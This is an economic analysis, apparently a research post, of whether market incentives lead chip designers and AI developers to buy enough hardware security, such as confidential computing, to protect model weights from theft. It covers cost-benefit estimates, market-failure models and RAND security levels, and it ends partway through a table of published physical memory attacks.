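A fleet costing $2.5 billion a year is large but realistic. According to Kshirsagar's *Lifespan of AI Chips*, the cloud company CoreWeave has bought at least 250,000 NVIDIA GPUs at roughly $30,000 each, or about $7.5 billion. Spread over three years, that comes to $2.5 billion a year, before electricity and buildings. The table shows how far protection would have to cut the yearly chance of theft on such a fleet. The 2% and 7% rows are close to the best and worst results in NVIDIA's own test, and the 30% row resembles what other testers measured on untuned software.

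| Slowdown | Yearly cost | Cut needed if a theft costs $1 billion | Cut needed if a theft costs $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $50 million | 5 percentage points | 0.5 points |
| 7% | $175 million | 17.5 points | 1.75 points |
| 30% | $750 million | 75 points | 7.5 points |

If the yearly chance of theft is 10%, a developer that stands to lose $1 billion will accept a 2% slowdown only if the protection at least halves the risk. It should refuse a 7% slowdown even if the protection would eliminate the risk. For society, with $10 billion at stake, a 7% slowdown is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by at least 1.75 percentage points. At a 2% slowdown, protection that cuts the risk by between 0.5 and 5 points is worthwhile for society but not for the developer. Better software narrows that range by reducing the slowdown.

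The yearly cost also depends on how long the chips last. Kshirsagar argues that AI chips are useful for one to three years, although companies depreciate them over five or six, and he invites corrections to his estimate. If the $7.5 billion fleet lasted six years, it would cost $1.25 billion a year, and a 2% slowdown would need to cut the risk by 2.5 percentage points to break even. If the fleet lasted one year, the slowdown would need to cut the risk by 15 points.

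NVIDIA doesn't charge separately for confidential computing, so the closest thing to a visible price is the speed customers lose by using it. In NVIDIA's test, the median loss was 3.5%, which means a customer needs about 3.6% more chip time to produce the same amount of text. In the worst case, it needs 8.1% more. A forecast of the "confidential computing market" would be a poor substitute for this figure. If it counted every Blackwell GPU that has the feature, it would mostly measure demand for AI chips, including demand from buyers who never turn the feature on.

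### What would a developer lose?

Training costs are one way to check the assumed $1 billion loss. The most expensive training runs now cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*. The final run is only a small part of the cost of developing a model. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. About $500 million of that went to the final runs behind its released models, and the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research.

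But the developer still has its own copy after a theft. The training cost is closer to what the thief saves than to what the developer loses, and even the thief may save less. Epoch AI notes that a competitor who learns what works could reproduce a leading model for a fraction of the original cost. Distillation is another way to reproduce a model for less. So a developer's research secrets may be worth more to a rival than the weights themselves, and secure chips don't stop an employee from taking those secrets to a new job.

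If someone steals a model, its developer loses the sales that go to whoever runs the copy, and may have to cut its prices. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026. At that pace, a stolen copy would have to take about 3% of a year's sales to cost Anthropic $1 billion in revenue, and the lost profit would be smaller. Most large businesses wouldn't knowingly buy a service based on stolen weights. A thief who sells only in countries that Anthropic doesn't serve would take hardly any of its sales, though the stolen model could still do harm there.

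Leading developers' fleets also cost far more than $2.5 billion a year. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. At that rate, a 2% slowdown across the whole fleet would cost about $800 million a year. If protection cut the yearly chance of theft by five percentage points, a theft would have to cost Anthropic $16 billion to justify the slowdown. That is about six months of the company's revenue.

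A developer can reduce this cost by leaving protection off where the weights matter little, as in experiments on small models. Based on OpenAI's 2024 figures, if a developer protected only $500 million of final training runs, a 10% slowdown would cost $50 million. That slowdown is at the low end of what testers have measured for training. But the developer can't leave protection off the machines that serve customers, because every one of them holds the weights and a thief needs only one unprotected copy.

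Extra sales are the other way to cover the cost of protection. A 2% slowdown on all of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 would have cost $179 million, or 1.1% of its revenue. If protection let a developer sell to enough banks and hospitals to earn that much extra profit, it would pay for itself even if it prevented no thefts. That seems more achievable than preventing a $16 billion loss, and it fits purchases so far, since developers and cloud companies have used protection to win business.

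### How quickly does a stolen model lose its value?

A stolen model loses commercial value as rivals learn to offer the same ability for less, partly because chips improve. Kshirsagar reports that NVIDIA's GB200 runs models four to five times as fast as the H100. Older models also fall behind as frontier developers spend more on training. Somebody who stole GPT-4's weights today would get a model that cost about a tenth as much to train as the current leaders.

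Suppose a model's commercial value halves every six months, and its developer replaces it every six months with another worth $1 billion at release. The model on the developer's machines is then worth about $720 million on average. Protection that slows the $2.5 billion fleet by 2% would have to cut the chance of theft by 6.9 percentage points to break even, instead of five. Rapid progress therefore weakens the case for protection only moderately, because the fleet always holds a fairly new model.

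Progress makes a bigger difference to old models. After about twenty months, a theft of the original model would cost the developer only $100 million. In the Gordon–Loeb example, αvL is then 1, so the developer has no commercial reason to spend anything on protecting the model. If the theft could still do $9 billion of damage to outsiders, the socially optimal spending would be about $85 million.

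How long the harm lasts depends on what else criminals can use, because only the harm the theft adds counts. Once anyone can download an equally capable model without safeguards, criminals have little reason to steal the old one, and the theft adds almost no harm. A cheaper rival service that filters requests and bans abusive users destroys much of the stolen model's commercial value but leaves most of its value to criminals, since a competitor's lower prices don't make the model worse at helping with a cyberattack.

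The harm from a stolen model could also fall as fast as its commercial value, or faster, when the threat is cyberattacks. If defenders use the newest models to find and repair weaknesses in their software, a stolen model may be most dangerous in its first few months. For misuse that has no quick fix, the harm probably lasts until comparable models are freely available, and the developer's reason to prevent the theft is likely to disappear before the harm does.

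### What people want to be paid for a slower computer

The calculations so far value speed by what the chips cost. In *How Much is Performance Worth to Users?*, Hastings, Chilton and Sethumadhavan (2022) measured its value to ordinary computer users by finding how much money people wanted in return for a slower machine. They recruited American workers through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and compared three methods of measuring this.

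In the most demanding experiment, participants let the researchers slow down their main computers. Each was offered a fixed amount between $0 and $9 a day. If they accepted, the researchers capped their processor's speed, cutting performance by 10%, 20% or 30%. Every 24 hours, participants could take the money for another day or return to full speed, for up to seven days, or fourteen in the 30% group. A program checked the processor's speed to detect cheating, and the researchers excluded people who had refused for reasons other than the price. They then estimated the offer at which a typical person became more likely to accept than refuse.

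The other two methods were quicker but used hypothetical offers. In a half-hour trial, people did three similar sets of chores, such as finding a picture online and adding it to a Word document, while the program secretly slowed the computer during one set. Afterwards the researchers told them about the slowdown and asked how much money they would want in return for accepting it permanently. For the last method, they surveyed 306 people who had experienced no slowdown.

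| Slowdown | Real slowdown, per day | Half-hour trial, permanent (median) | Survey, per day | Survey, permanent (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2.27 | $127 | $11.32 | $499 |
| 20% | $4.07 | $169 | $25.26 | $1,214 |
| 30% | $4.43 | $823 | $27.32 | $3,723 |

People who had only imagined a slowdown wanted several times as much money as people who had experienced one. Hastings and colleagues conclude that surveys are a poor way to measure the value of speed. The survey's daily figures for 20% and 30% slowdowns are especially doubtful because both exceed its largest offer, $20. In the half-hour trial, only about a fifth of participants could tell which set of chores had been slow. In the experiment with real money, all but one of those who accepted the first offer stayed to the end. The researchers suggest that resistance to slowdowns may be more psychological than practical, and that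 designers have more room for security features than they think.

The samples were small, with 26 to 30 people in each version of the paid experiment and 12 to 20 at each level of the trial. In the experiment, the reported acceptances and refusals don't add up to the totals for the 10% and 20% groups, and the uncertainty ranges for 20% and 30% overlap almost completely. The trial's tasks put little strain on a computer.

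The daily and permanent figures are also hard to reconcile. Hastings and colleagues show how a designer might use the daily figures, with an example in which ransomware costs a user $1,000 a year on a computer that lasts two years. A defence that slows the machine by 30% would cost the user about $3,241 over that time, more than the $2,000 it saves. A defence with a 10% slowdown would cost $1,657 and be worth having. But people in the half-hour trial wanted only $823 to accept a 30% slowdown permanently, which would make the slower defence worth having too. The daily figures probably overstate the long-run cost, since many people could buy a faster computer for less than $1,657.

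Hastings and colleagues warn that researchers still need to run such experiments on servers, whose buyers know more about what they are getting. A home computer is idle much of the time, so a slower processor may only make its user wait a little longer. Data centre operators try to keep their chips busy, and their engineers would notice a 2% slowdown that no home user could detect.

On the other hand, a data-centre operator can usually make up for lost speed by buying more chips, so the cost of those chips limits how much the operator loses. If a GPU costs $30,000 and lasts three years, a 10% slowdown costs about $2.74 per GPU per day. Home users wanted almost as much for a machine that probably cost a small fraction of the price. Data-centre buyers should therefore be more willing than home users to accept a slowdown, relative to the value of their hardware.

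That ceiling doesn't apply when chips are scarce, because a developer that can't get more of them has to turn customers away or delay research. If all of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 had depended on chips running at full capacity, a 2% slowdown would have cost it about $326 million in sales, nearly twice the $179 million it would have paid for the missing capacity.

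## Why might a market supply less hardware security than society needs?

The calculations so far assume a buyer that knows what a security feature does and can buy as much security as it wants. Buyers of AI chips are rarely in that position. They choose from features that designers planned years earlier, and they often can't tell how well those features work. Hastings and Sethumadhavan (2020), in *A New Doctrine for Hardware Security*, argue that hardware stays insecure mainly because the companies able to fix it avoid the cost, even when engineers have solutions. Their appendix lists four market failures: hidden quality, the prisoner's dilemma, misaligned incentives and free riding. They had ordinary processors and memory chips in mind. AI chips have fewer sellers and some very well-informed buyers, so the arguments may apply less strongly to them.

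### Losses that fall on outsiders

Incentives are misaligned when the company responsible for security doesn't bear the losses from a security failure. If a flaw in a processor lets an attacker read a bank's secret keys, the bank bears the loss rather than the processor's designer. The price can correct this if the bank knows about the flaw when it buys the processor, because it will pay less and the designer will lose money by leaving the flaw in.

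A product's price doesn't include losses to people outside the sale. Bliss, Gordon and colleagues (2020) write in *A Research Ecosystem for Secure Computing* that profit-oriented firms "routinely ignore" such losses when they decide how much to spend on security. Gordon also co-developed the Gordon–Loeb formula.

A stolen model could harm people outside the company that developed it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A thief who copied the weights could remove many of those safeguards. A hostile government could use a stolen American model against America's allies, who have no say in an American developer's security budget. Rival developers could lose customers to a cheap copy of a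 competitor's model, and a disaster involving one stolen model might lead to restrictions on all developers.

But leaks also benefit some people. Suppose a theft costs the developer $1 billion in profit because a rival starts selling the same ability for less, which saves customers $700 million. Even if we ignore the thief's profits, the commercial loss to society is only $300 million, so the developer has a reason to spend more on preventing the theft than society would want. In the earlier notation, E′(s), the benefit to outsiders from one more unit of security, is negative. The calculation changes if developers who expect theft invest less in their next model, because later customers then also lose.

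Some of the protection a developer buys may also just divert thieves to other companies. If a criminal who can't break into one company's servers robs its competitor instead, the first company benefits but society is no better off.

The case that markets undersupply security is strong when a stolen model would let somebody do serious damage that freely available models don't allow. It is weak when the thief mostly wants to undercut the developer's prices, because customers gain from the cheaper service. The case is more straightforward for sabotage, which has no such benefit. But if a hidden circuit corrupts a hospital's AI system, the hospital and its supplier would bear some of the loss, so they already have a reason to prevent it.

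### Security that buyers can't see

In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) used second-hand cars to explain how hidden quality can ruin a market. Suppose half the cars on sale are good and half are lemons. A good car is worth $10,000 to its owner and $11,000 to a buyer, while a lemon is worth $4,000 to its owner and $5,000 to a buyer. A buyer who can't tell them apart will offer at most $8,000, the average value to a buyer. Owners of good cars refuse, so only lemons are left, and buyers who realise this offer no more than $5,000. The good cars go unsold, even though selling them would have benefited both sides.

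A chip designer, unlike the owner of a used car, chooses the quality of what it sells. Suppose buyers would pay $3,000 more for a secure accelerator, and the protection adds $2,000 to the cost of making one. A competitor can leave out the protection, make the same security claims and charge the same price, earning $2,000 more per chip than the honest designer. Once buyers learn to ignore such claims, they stop paying extra for security. Designers then have no reason to build the protection, even though it would be worth $1,000 more to buyers than it costs to add.

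Buyers can test a chip's speed by timing their own software on it, but they can't check its security as easily. Bliss and colleagues note that checking whether a system does its job is much easier than finding all its vulnerabilities, which may be impossible. A designer with a limited budget therefore has a reason to spend it on what customers can measure.

Large buyers of AI chips are far better informed than someone looking at a used car. A hyperscaler that buys 200,000 accelerators can spend $20 million on attacking samples in a laboratory, which adds only $100 to the cost of each chip. For a hospital with eight accelerators, the same tests would cost $2.5 million per chip. Smaller buyers benefit from the hyperscaler's tests if the designer fixes the flaws in every chip it sells. Akerlof also discussed institutions that counteract buyers' uncertainty about quality, such as brand names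 and guarantees. The published firmware reviews organised by the Open Compute Project serve a similar purpose.

Hastings and Sethumadhavan also acknowledge that informed customers can push companies to improve security. They think large buyers of memory chips probably pushed the industry's standards body to take the Rowhammer flaw seriously, and that publicity about Meltdown, a flaw in Intel's processors, gave Intel a commercial reason to fix it.

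The existence of expert buyers is a strong reply to the lemons argument where their interests match everyone else's. A hyperscaler wants to know whether one tenant can break into another's share of a server. But confidential computing protects tenants from the hyperscaler, which loses money from weak protection only if tenants notice and leave. A hospital renting those servers can't get much reassurance from tests run by the company it is trying to keep out. It needs an independent test, or another customer, such as Apple, with the engineers to examine the system and the bargaining power to demand changes.

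Some flaws are unknown to both the buyer and the designer, so this isn't a lemons problem, where the seller knows more than the buyer. Whether people search hard enough for these flaws depends on who pays for the search and who benefits from it.

### The race for speed

Even if chip designers would all be better off selling secure chips, each may have a reason not to go first. Imagine two designers, A and B, whose buyers can compare the speed of their chips but not their security. Protection slows a chip a little, so a designer that leaves it out takes sales from one that doesn't. If both leave it out, leaks from either designer's chips make banks and hospitals wary of AI chips in general, and total sales fall. The table gives each designer's yearly profit in billions of dollars, using invented figures.

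| | B protects its chips | B leaves protection out |
|---|---|---|
| **A protects its chips** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 6, B earns 13 |
| **A leaves protection out** | A earns 13, B earns 6 | A earns 8, B earns 8 |

If B protects its chips, A earns 10 by protecting its own and 13 by leaving them unprotected. If B doesn't protect its chips, A earns 6 by protecting its own and 8 by leaving them unprotected. A therefore earns more without protection whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both leave their chips unprotected and earn 8 each, though they would earn 10 each if both protected them. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

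This result depends on buyers being unable to tell whether a chip is protected. Suppose they can tell, and they pay the maker of a protected chip a premium worth $4 billion a year in total. A would then earn 14 instead of 13 when B protects its chips, and 10 instead of 8 when B doesn't, so both makers would include the protection. With a premium of $2.5 billion, each maker's best choice depends on what the other does, and one sells security while the other sells speed. The market looked a little like this in early 2026, when NVIDIA offered confidential computing on the chip and its competitors did not, although they may have had other reasons.

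The dilemma is also milder when customers can turn the protection off. NVIDIA's confidential mode is optional, so a customer that cares only about speed can run the same chip without the slowdown, and offering the mode doesn't put NVIDIA at a disadvantage on speed. NVIDIA still bears the design costs and the risk of delay, but these are smaller burdens than a permanent slowdown on every chip it sells.

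NVIDIA's dominance should also help, because its customers have spent years writing software for its chips and few would switch suppliers over a 2% or 3% loss of speed. NVIDIA is still under pressure to make its chips faster, since Google and Amazon can run their own and other customers can keep using last year's chips if a new generation isn't worth buying. But the model of two equal competitors, each afraid to be the first to slow its chips, fits this market poorly.

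### How a dominant designer chooses quality

A company with little competition can afford more security, but it may not want to supply the right amount. *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (Spence, 1975) showed that a monopolist chooses quality based on its value to the marginal buyer, rather than to all buyers. Suppose the monopolist sells all its chips at a single price. The marginal buyer is the one who is undecided at that price. If the monopolist improves quality and raises the price by more than the improvement is worth to this buyer, it loses the sale. Keener buyers may value the improvement far more, but the price doesn't reflect that.

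Let q be the level of security, p(x, q) the price at which the designer can sell x chips, and c(x, q) the total cost of making them. For a given number of chips, the designer raises security until

x · ∂p(x, q)/∂q = ∂c(x, q)/∂q.

The left side is the marginal buyer's value for a little more security, multiplied by the number of chips. Society would want the designer to add up what every buyer gains:

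∫₀ˣ ∂p(v, q)/∂q dv = ∂c(x, q)/∂q.

If we divide both sides by x, the designer's rule uses the marginal buyer's value and society's rule uses the average buyer's. *Environmental Quality and Monopoly Pricing* (Amir, Gama and Maret, 2019), which applies Spence's model to green products, explains that the monopolist can therefore supply too little quality or too much.

Suppose a security feature costs $500 per chip. The average buyer values it at $1,000, but the marginal buyer is a start-up that values it at $200. The designer can raise its price by only $200 without losing sales, so it leaves the feature out, although society would have gained $500 per chip. Now suppose the average buyer values the feature at $200, but the marginal buyer is a bank that hesitates to use AI because it fears leaks, and values the feature at $800. The designer adds the feature, raises the price by $800 and earns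 an extra $300 per chip. Most customers pay for a feature they hardly want because the chip is still worth more to them than its price, and society loses $300 per chip.

NVIDIA's own account suggests that the market for AI chips is closer to the example of the bank, since it says that worries about privacy delay AI projects and reduce its sales. The leading AI developers are closer to the opposite case. They would buy accelerators with or without better protection, so their wishes affect the price very little, even though they probably value security more than most buyers do. But Spence's problem is one of missing information, and a few huge customers can tell NVIDIA what they want. A single customer's request was enough to start its work on confidential computing.

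Amir and colleagues show that a monopolist that can't change its price always supplies too little quality. A better product brings in some new customers, but the company earns nothing more from those who would have bought anyway, even though they benefit too. During a chip shortage the incentive could be weaker still, because a designer that already sells everything it can make gets no extra sales from a more secure chip. It has to raise the price to benefit, and NVIDIA doesn't charge separately for confidential computing.

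A designer can also sell several versions of a chip. Dall'Ara and Sartori (2026), in *Screening in digital monopolies*, study products such as software, where nearly all the cost goes into developing the best version and the seller can make worse ones for free by removing features. Society would want everybody to have the best version, since degrading it saves nothing. The monopolist instead sells degraded versions to less eager customers, so that the eager ones pay more for the full product. It also invests less in the best version than society would want, because improving it brings extra revenue only from the customers who buy it. If it could sell only one version, it would invest even less.

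In the model, competition doesn't fix this underinvestment. When several companies develop competing products, a price war drives the price of the second-best product to zero, so only the company with the best product earns anything. The risk of ending up second discourages all the companies from investing. With competition, more customers get an undamaged product, but that product is worse than it would be without competition.

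The result on versions probably applies to chips better than the result on competition. Designing a security feature is a one-off cost too, and a designer can disable the feature on cheaper chips for almost nothing. The price war is harder to imagine, because each chip costs a lot to manufacture and no company would give away its second-best accelerator.

### When several companies share the defence

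Protecting a model takes work by chip designers, cloud companies and the developer, and how their efforts combine affects how much each of them does. Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, compares three simple cases. Company i spends effort xᵢ, at a cost of cᵢ per unit, and gains vᵢ if the system holds. With two companies, its expected payoff is

P(F(x₁, x₂)) · vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ,

where P is the chance that the system holds and F describes how the efforts combine:

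- **Total effort:** F = x₁ + x₂, as when several builders strengthen the same wall.
- **Weakest link:** F is the smaller of the two efforts, as when attackers climb the wall at its lowest point.
- **Best shot:** F is the larger of the two, as when a city has several walls and only the highest one matters.

The search for flaws in a widely used chip is close to a "total effort" problem, in which security depends on the sum of everyone's work. A flaw found by anyone helps every owner of the chip, provided the designer repairs it. Varian shows that in such cases the company with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work, the others free ride, and the total is always too small. Suppose ten cloud companies would benefit equally from testing, and an extra day of testing becomes half as useful each time the total number of days doubles. If one company alone would pay for 100 days,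 the ten together will also pay for only 100, although 1,000 would be best for society.

Free riding is less of a problem when it comes to installing security updates. Hastings and Sethumadhavan compare a customer who skips an update that slows its machine to someone who skips a vaccine and relies on everyone else's immunity. The comparison works for viruses that spread from computer to computer, but a data centre with vulnerable accelerators gets little protection from updates that others install, so it has a good reason to install its own.

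An open design for a root of trust, such as Caliptra, is closer to the best-shot case, because one good design can serve everybody. Varian finds the same free riding in this case as in the total-effort case. The hyperscalers and chip makers behind Caliptra overcame at least some of it by sharing the work, which shows that small groups of companies don't always wait for each other to act.

**Weights held on several makers' chips** fit the weakest-link case. A thief needs only one copy, so weights are only as secure as the least secure chip or data centre that holds them, as elsiejang1 writes. This problem may be growing. In October 2025 OpenAI announced deals with AMD and Broadcom to add to its NVIDIA chips, and Anthropic already used three families of accelerator.

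Suppose a developer puts the same model on chips from three makers. Each maker faces a cost of 1 per unit of effort, and the three value the model's safety at 8, 6 and 3. If the benefit of extra effort again halves whenever the security level doubles, the makers would choose levels of 8, 6 and 3 if each acted alone. But once the third maker stops at 3, the others gain nothing by going further, because a thief will attack the third maker's chips. The three together would do best with a level of about 5.7 on every chip, which is almost twice what they get, though less than the 8 that the first maker would choose alone.

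The gap comes from differences between the makers. Varian proves that in the weakest-link case, any number of makers with the same costs and the same amount to gain could reach exactly the level of security that is best for them as a group. That level doesn't take the public's interests into account. The makers could also get stuck at a lower level, with each waiting for the others, but Varian shows that this doesn't happen if they act in turn and can see what earlier makers did. When companies differ, adding more of them makes security worse, because the newcomer may be the least careful one yet.

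The developer can limit the risk from the weakest link because it chooses where the weights go. It can keep its most valuable models off the least secure chips, or put those chips in better-guarded buildings and let fewer people near them. Guards and chip security then partly substitute for each other, which makes this closer to a total-effort problem, with one company paying for both. Elsiejang1 warns that a developer will find these restrictions harder to maintain as it uses more kinds of hardware, and the temptation to use any available chip is strongest during a shortage.

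The public's safety also depends on the least secure developer. If five companies have models that could help somebody carry out a serious attack, a thief needs to steal only one. A developer with excellent security gets the commercial benefit of protecting its own model, but it can't protect the public from a theft at a careless competitor.

### Suppliers, customers and who captures the benefit

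A chip designer sells to cloud companies and AI developers, which sell to everybody else, so the designer may not be paid for all the benefits of its security work. Nikita Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* analyses this problem for an AI provider that supplies a model to several competing businesses. In one example, the businesses are travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking.

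The provider first decides how much safety work to do, then bargains with each business over a fee. Each business adds safety work of its own, and then the businesses compete for customers. Accidents cost the businesses money but cost the provider nothing directly. The provider benefits from safety only because businesses will pay more for a safer model, and it has to share that gain with them in the bargaining.

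Let n be the provider's safety work and k the work of one business. The resulting level of safety is k + n^ρ, where ρ lies between 0 and 1 and shows how well the provider's general work carries over to the business's own tasks. Let φ be the provider's share of the gain. If businesses pay a subscription and still do some safety work themselves, the provider does roughly

φ^(1/(1−ρ))

times the work that would be best for the industry. With both φ and ρ at one half, that is a quarter of the right amount. The businesses would collectively be willing to pay for more, but each bargains separately, so no such deal comes about.

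Competition among the businesses has the opposite effect. A travel agency that cuts its accident costs can win customers from its rivals, which benefits the agency but not the industry as a whole. Tsoy's formulas imply that with five businesses selling fairly similar products (a similarity of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1), a business's own benefit from avoiding accidents is about 3.7 times the benefit to the industry. It is also about 18% more than the benefit to society, excluding the direct harm to customers from accidents, so such businesses would, if anything, do too much safety work.

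Businesses also make up for the provider's neglect by doing more themselves, until each reaches the level of safety it wanted anyway. Safety ends up the same but costs more, because every business repeats work that the provider could have done once.

**If a chip's designer does too little about security, its customers can only partly fill the gap.** A cloud company can add guards, cameras and software to a data centre, but it can't encrypt the memory inside an accelerator that wasn't built to support it.

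The provider's problem also applies to a chip designer, which does its security work once for all its customers and recovers only what it can collect through the price. NVIDIA's strong bargaining position also helps. If it captured 90% of the gain, the same formula would give 81% of the right amount of work instead of 25%. Competition between AI developers could also raise demand for secure chips, as long as their customers can see the difference in security and the developers suffer when something goes wrong. But competition gives a developer no reason to protect members of the public who buy nothing from any of the developers.

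Having more chip designers might not change much. In an extension of Tsoy's model with several providers and some obstacle to switching between them, fees fall but the amount of safety work stays the same. This result contrasts with Dall'Ara and Sartori's price war, and is a reason not to expect NVIDIA's competitors to improve or worsen security much.

Another extension adds the harm that customers suffer from accidents. Including this harm does not always raise the optimal amount of safety work. Safer AI is cheaper to use, so businesses use more of it, and the accidents that no amount of work can prevent become more common. Something similar could happen with chips. If better protection persuades hospitals to put far more patient records on rented accelerators, more records will leak when the protection fails, though many more patients will also have benefited from the system.

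The model assumes that safety improves smoothly with spending, as when a company collects more training data, but a designer either builds a secure link between chips or doesn't. The model also leaves out catastrophes, which are the main reason to worry about stolen weights. So it is more useful for showing who has a reason to pay for security than for estimating how much security the market fails to supply.

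### Designing for a threat that hasn't arrived

Chip designers have to choose security features long before their customers know what they need. NVIDIA's confidential computing took about four years to go from early research to its first customers, and when the work began, few companies owned a model that a foreign government would have wanted to steal. If NVIDIA had waited until the danger was obvious, the protection would have arrived several years later.

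Ordinary processors had the technology long before GPUs did. elsiejang1 dates versions of it to 2004 for Arm, 2015 for Intel and 2017 for AMD. The delay for GPUs isn't necessarily a market failure, because for most of that time they held little worth protecting.

Official guidance was also slow. NIST, the US standards agency, last updated its guidance on confidential computing in February 2023, five months before the first confidential GPUs. elsiejang1 found that the guidance still didn't cover accelerators in early 2026. Without an agreed specification, buyers find it harder to say what they want, and designers have less reason to believe that several buyers want the same thing.

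Uncertainty affects governments too, so it doesn't by itself make markets worse than governments at supplying security. Suppose a feature costs $50 million to design into a chip, and there is a 20% chance that customers will want it three years later, when it would be worth $400 million to them. The feature is worth $80 million on average, so a designer that could collect the full value would build it. A designer that could collect only half would expect $40 million, which is less than the design cost, and wouldn't build it.

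The designer would probably collect less than the full value of the protection. Its future customers may not exist yet, and those that do can't easily promise to pay for protection against a threat they haven't identified. Once the designer has spent the $50 million, a large buyer can push for a lower price, knowing the designer can't get the money back. Anyone who would suffer from a stolen model but never buys a chip pays nothing.

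Customers also can't add most of these features later. A designer can correct some mistakes with new firmware, but a chip with no circuits for encrypting its memory will never encrypt it at a useful speed. Bliss and colleagues complain that engineers often secure a system only after they have designed or even installed it. Securing a system this late is expensive with software, and with chips it can mean waiting for the next generation and buying a new fleet.

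AI companies replace their chips quickly, which is the best reason to think this problem is manageable. NVIDIA went from protecting one GPU to protecting a rack of 72 in three generations, and if accelerators are useful for only one to three years, as Kshirsagar argues, an insecure generation won't stay in service for long. But replacing insecure chips doesn't help if model weights are stolen first, because the company can't get them back.

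## Which attacks do today's AI chips leave open, and does that show a market failure?

Researchers have used equipment that costs less than a laptop to break some of the protections that AI customers already pay for. The chip makers have declined to fix the flaws. This may not be a market failure, although it looks like one.

One test for market failure is to imagine a buyer who fully understands an attack and would bear all the harm from it, including harm to outsiders. If this buyer would pay for protection against the attack and real buyers don't, the market has failed. If even this buyer wouldn't pay, the risk isn't worth removing.

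### What it would take to keep out a determined state

The usual scale for judging how well model weights are protected comes from RAND (2024), an American research organisation that interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. Irregular, formerly called Pattern Labs, helped write the report, and its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*, counts 38 distinct ways of attacking the weights. RAND defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers a developer could keep out. Ladish (2024), in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, and Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, describe the levels roughly as follows.

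| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Opportunists, such as ransomware gangs and senders of mass phishing messages |
| SL3 | Well-resourced criminal groups, and insiders |
| SL4 | Most moderately resourced state operations, including top states with more important targets |
| SL5 | The most capable states, when the developer is a top target |

In February 2024 Ladish, who had worked on security at Anthropic, guessed that most leading laboratories were between SL2 and SL3. In May 2025 Thiergart, who co-leads a group that aims to make SL5 possible, thought most were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4 and some well behind. These are informal estimates by people who want more security, and developers may have improved since. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a first attempt to write down requirements for SL5, describes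 it as security that could "plausibly thwart top-priority operations by the world's most cyber-capable institutions".

Ladish expects commercial incentives to take companies to SL3, and some to SL4, but not to SL5. Ladish roughly guessed that SL5 would take a third of an AI company's budget. Anthropic is now spending at a rate of about $40 billion a year on computing and infrastructure, and a third of that is more than $13 billion. Even if SL5 eliminated a 10% yearly chance of theft, a theft would have to cost over $130 billion to justify that expense. The ideal buyer might accept that expense to protect a model that could help somebody start a pandemic, but not an ordinary chatbot.

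The true share is probably lower by now, because much of the cost is research that doesn't grow with the company. If SL5 cost $500 million a year, the break-even loss would be $5 billion. In the earlier example, where a theft costs the developer $1 billion and society $10 billion in total, society would want SL5 but the developer wouldn't buy it. So whether the lack of SL5 is a market failure depends heavily on its cost, which nobody knows well.

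Governments also struggle to stop the best attackers, even though they care about national security in a way that companies may not. An organisation can bear the full loss from an attack and still fail to prevent it. Ladish points out that Chinese hackers stole many of the plans for the F-35 fighter, partly by breaking into less secure contractors, although the US had spent more than $50 billion on the intellectual property.

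The levels also describe the security of a whole organisation, and secure chips would be only one part of that. Thiergart noted that some developers still kept weights on researchers' own computers. RAND points out that a leading model's weights fill terabytes, which makes them hard to smuggle out unnoticed, and that most people who use a model don't need to read its weights directly. A developer can therefore get some protection without new chips by restricting access and watching for large transfers.

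### More protected memory, with weaker protection

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), an early TEE, is the clearest case of a chip maker trading security for something customers wanted. The first version, for personal computers, encrypted a small region of memory and detected tampering. The processor encrypted each protected block using a counter that changed with every write, so the same data looked different each time it was stored.

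An attacker might still put back an old block together with its old counter. To prevent this, engineers used an integrity tree, in which a second layer of counters protected the first, a third protected the second, and so on up to a single root inside the processor, where the attacker couldn't change it.

The processor had to check the tree whenever it read protected memory, and a larger region needed a taller tree. *SecScale* (2024), a proposal for a faster design, says Intel limited the region to 128 or 256 megabytes for this reason. In the smaller version, the security records took up 32 megabytes.

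That was enough for passwords and fingerprints, but cloud customers had begun to put whole applications inside the protected area. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025; first published by Intel in 2021) describes how Intel adapted SGX to servers. Another layer in the tree would have protected eight times as much memory, but the extra checks would have slowed programs further. Intel removed the tree instead. This left only a small delay on each memory access for encryption, and Intel could raise the limit to 512 gigabytes per processor, about 2,000 times the old 256 megabytes.

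The new version still stopped malicious software from reading protected data, changing it or restoring old copies. But it no longer detected when an attacker with access to the memory hardware changed data or restored old copies. It kept data secret from such an attacker only if they saw only one snapshot of the encrypted data. Johnson and colleagues set out these protections and their limits in a table, so Intel did not hide what it had given up.

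The ideal buyer would probably have made the same choice for AI. The old design could not have protected a large model, because a terabyte of weights is about 4,000 times the size of its 256-megabyte protected region. Intel also offers a middle option on newer processors, which checks memory for some kinds of tampering. Protecting a terabyte as strongly as the first SGX protected its small region may need more research. If nobody yet knows how to do that at a reasonable price, the lack of such a product doesn't by itself show a market failure.

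### Cheap attacks on expensive servers

In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks that exploit the weaker protection. All three require physical access to the server's motherboard to attach a device to its memory.

| Attack | Cost of equipment | What the researchers exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | Protected data on Intel and AMD servers |
| WireTap | At most about $1,000 | Intel SGX data, including attestation keys |
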